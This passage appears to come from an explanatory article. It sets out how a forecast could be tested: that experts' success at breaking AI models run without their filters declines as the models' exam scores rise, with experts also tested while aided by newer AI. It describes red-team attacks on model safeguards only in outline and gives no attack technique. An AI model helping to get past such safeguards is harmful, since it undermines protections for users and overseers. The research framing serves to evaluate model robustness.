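To confirm the forecast convincingly, researchers would have to make predictions for models that did not yet exist. The same experts, with the same tools and time, would then attack each new model without its filters. Their success rate would have to decline along the predicted curve as the models' exam scores rose, even for models whose developers had put little extra work into safety training. The researchers would also have to test the same experts with help from the latest AI models, because real attackers will have that help. If experts keep breaking models that score well above them on exams and have only ordinary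 safety training, the forecast is wrong.
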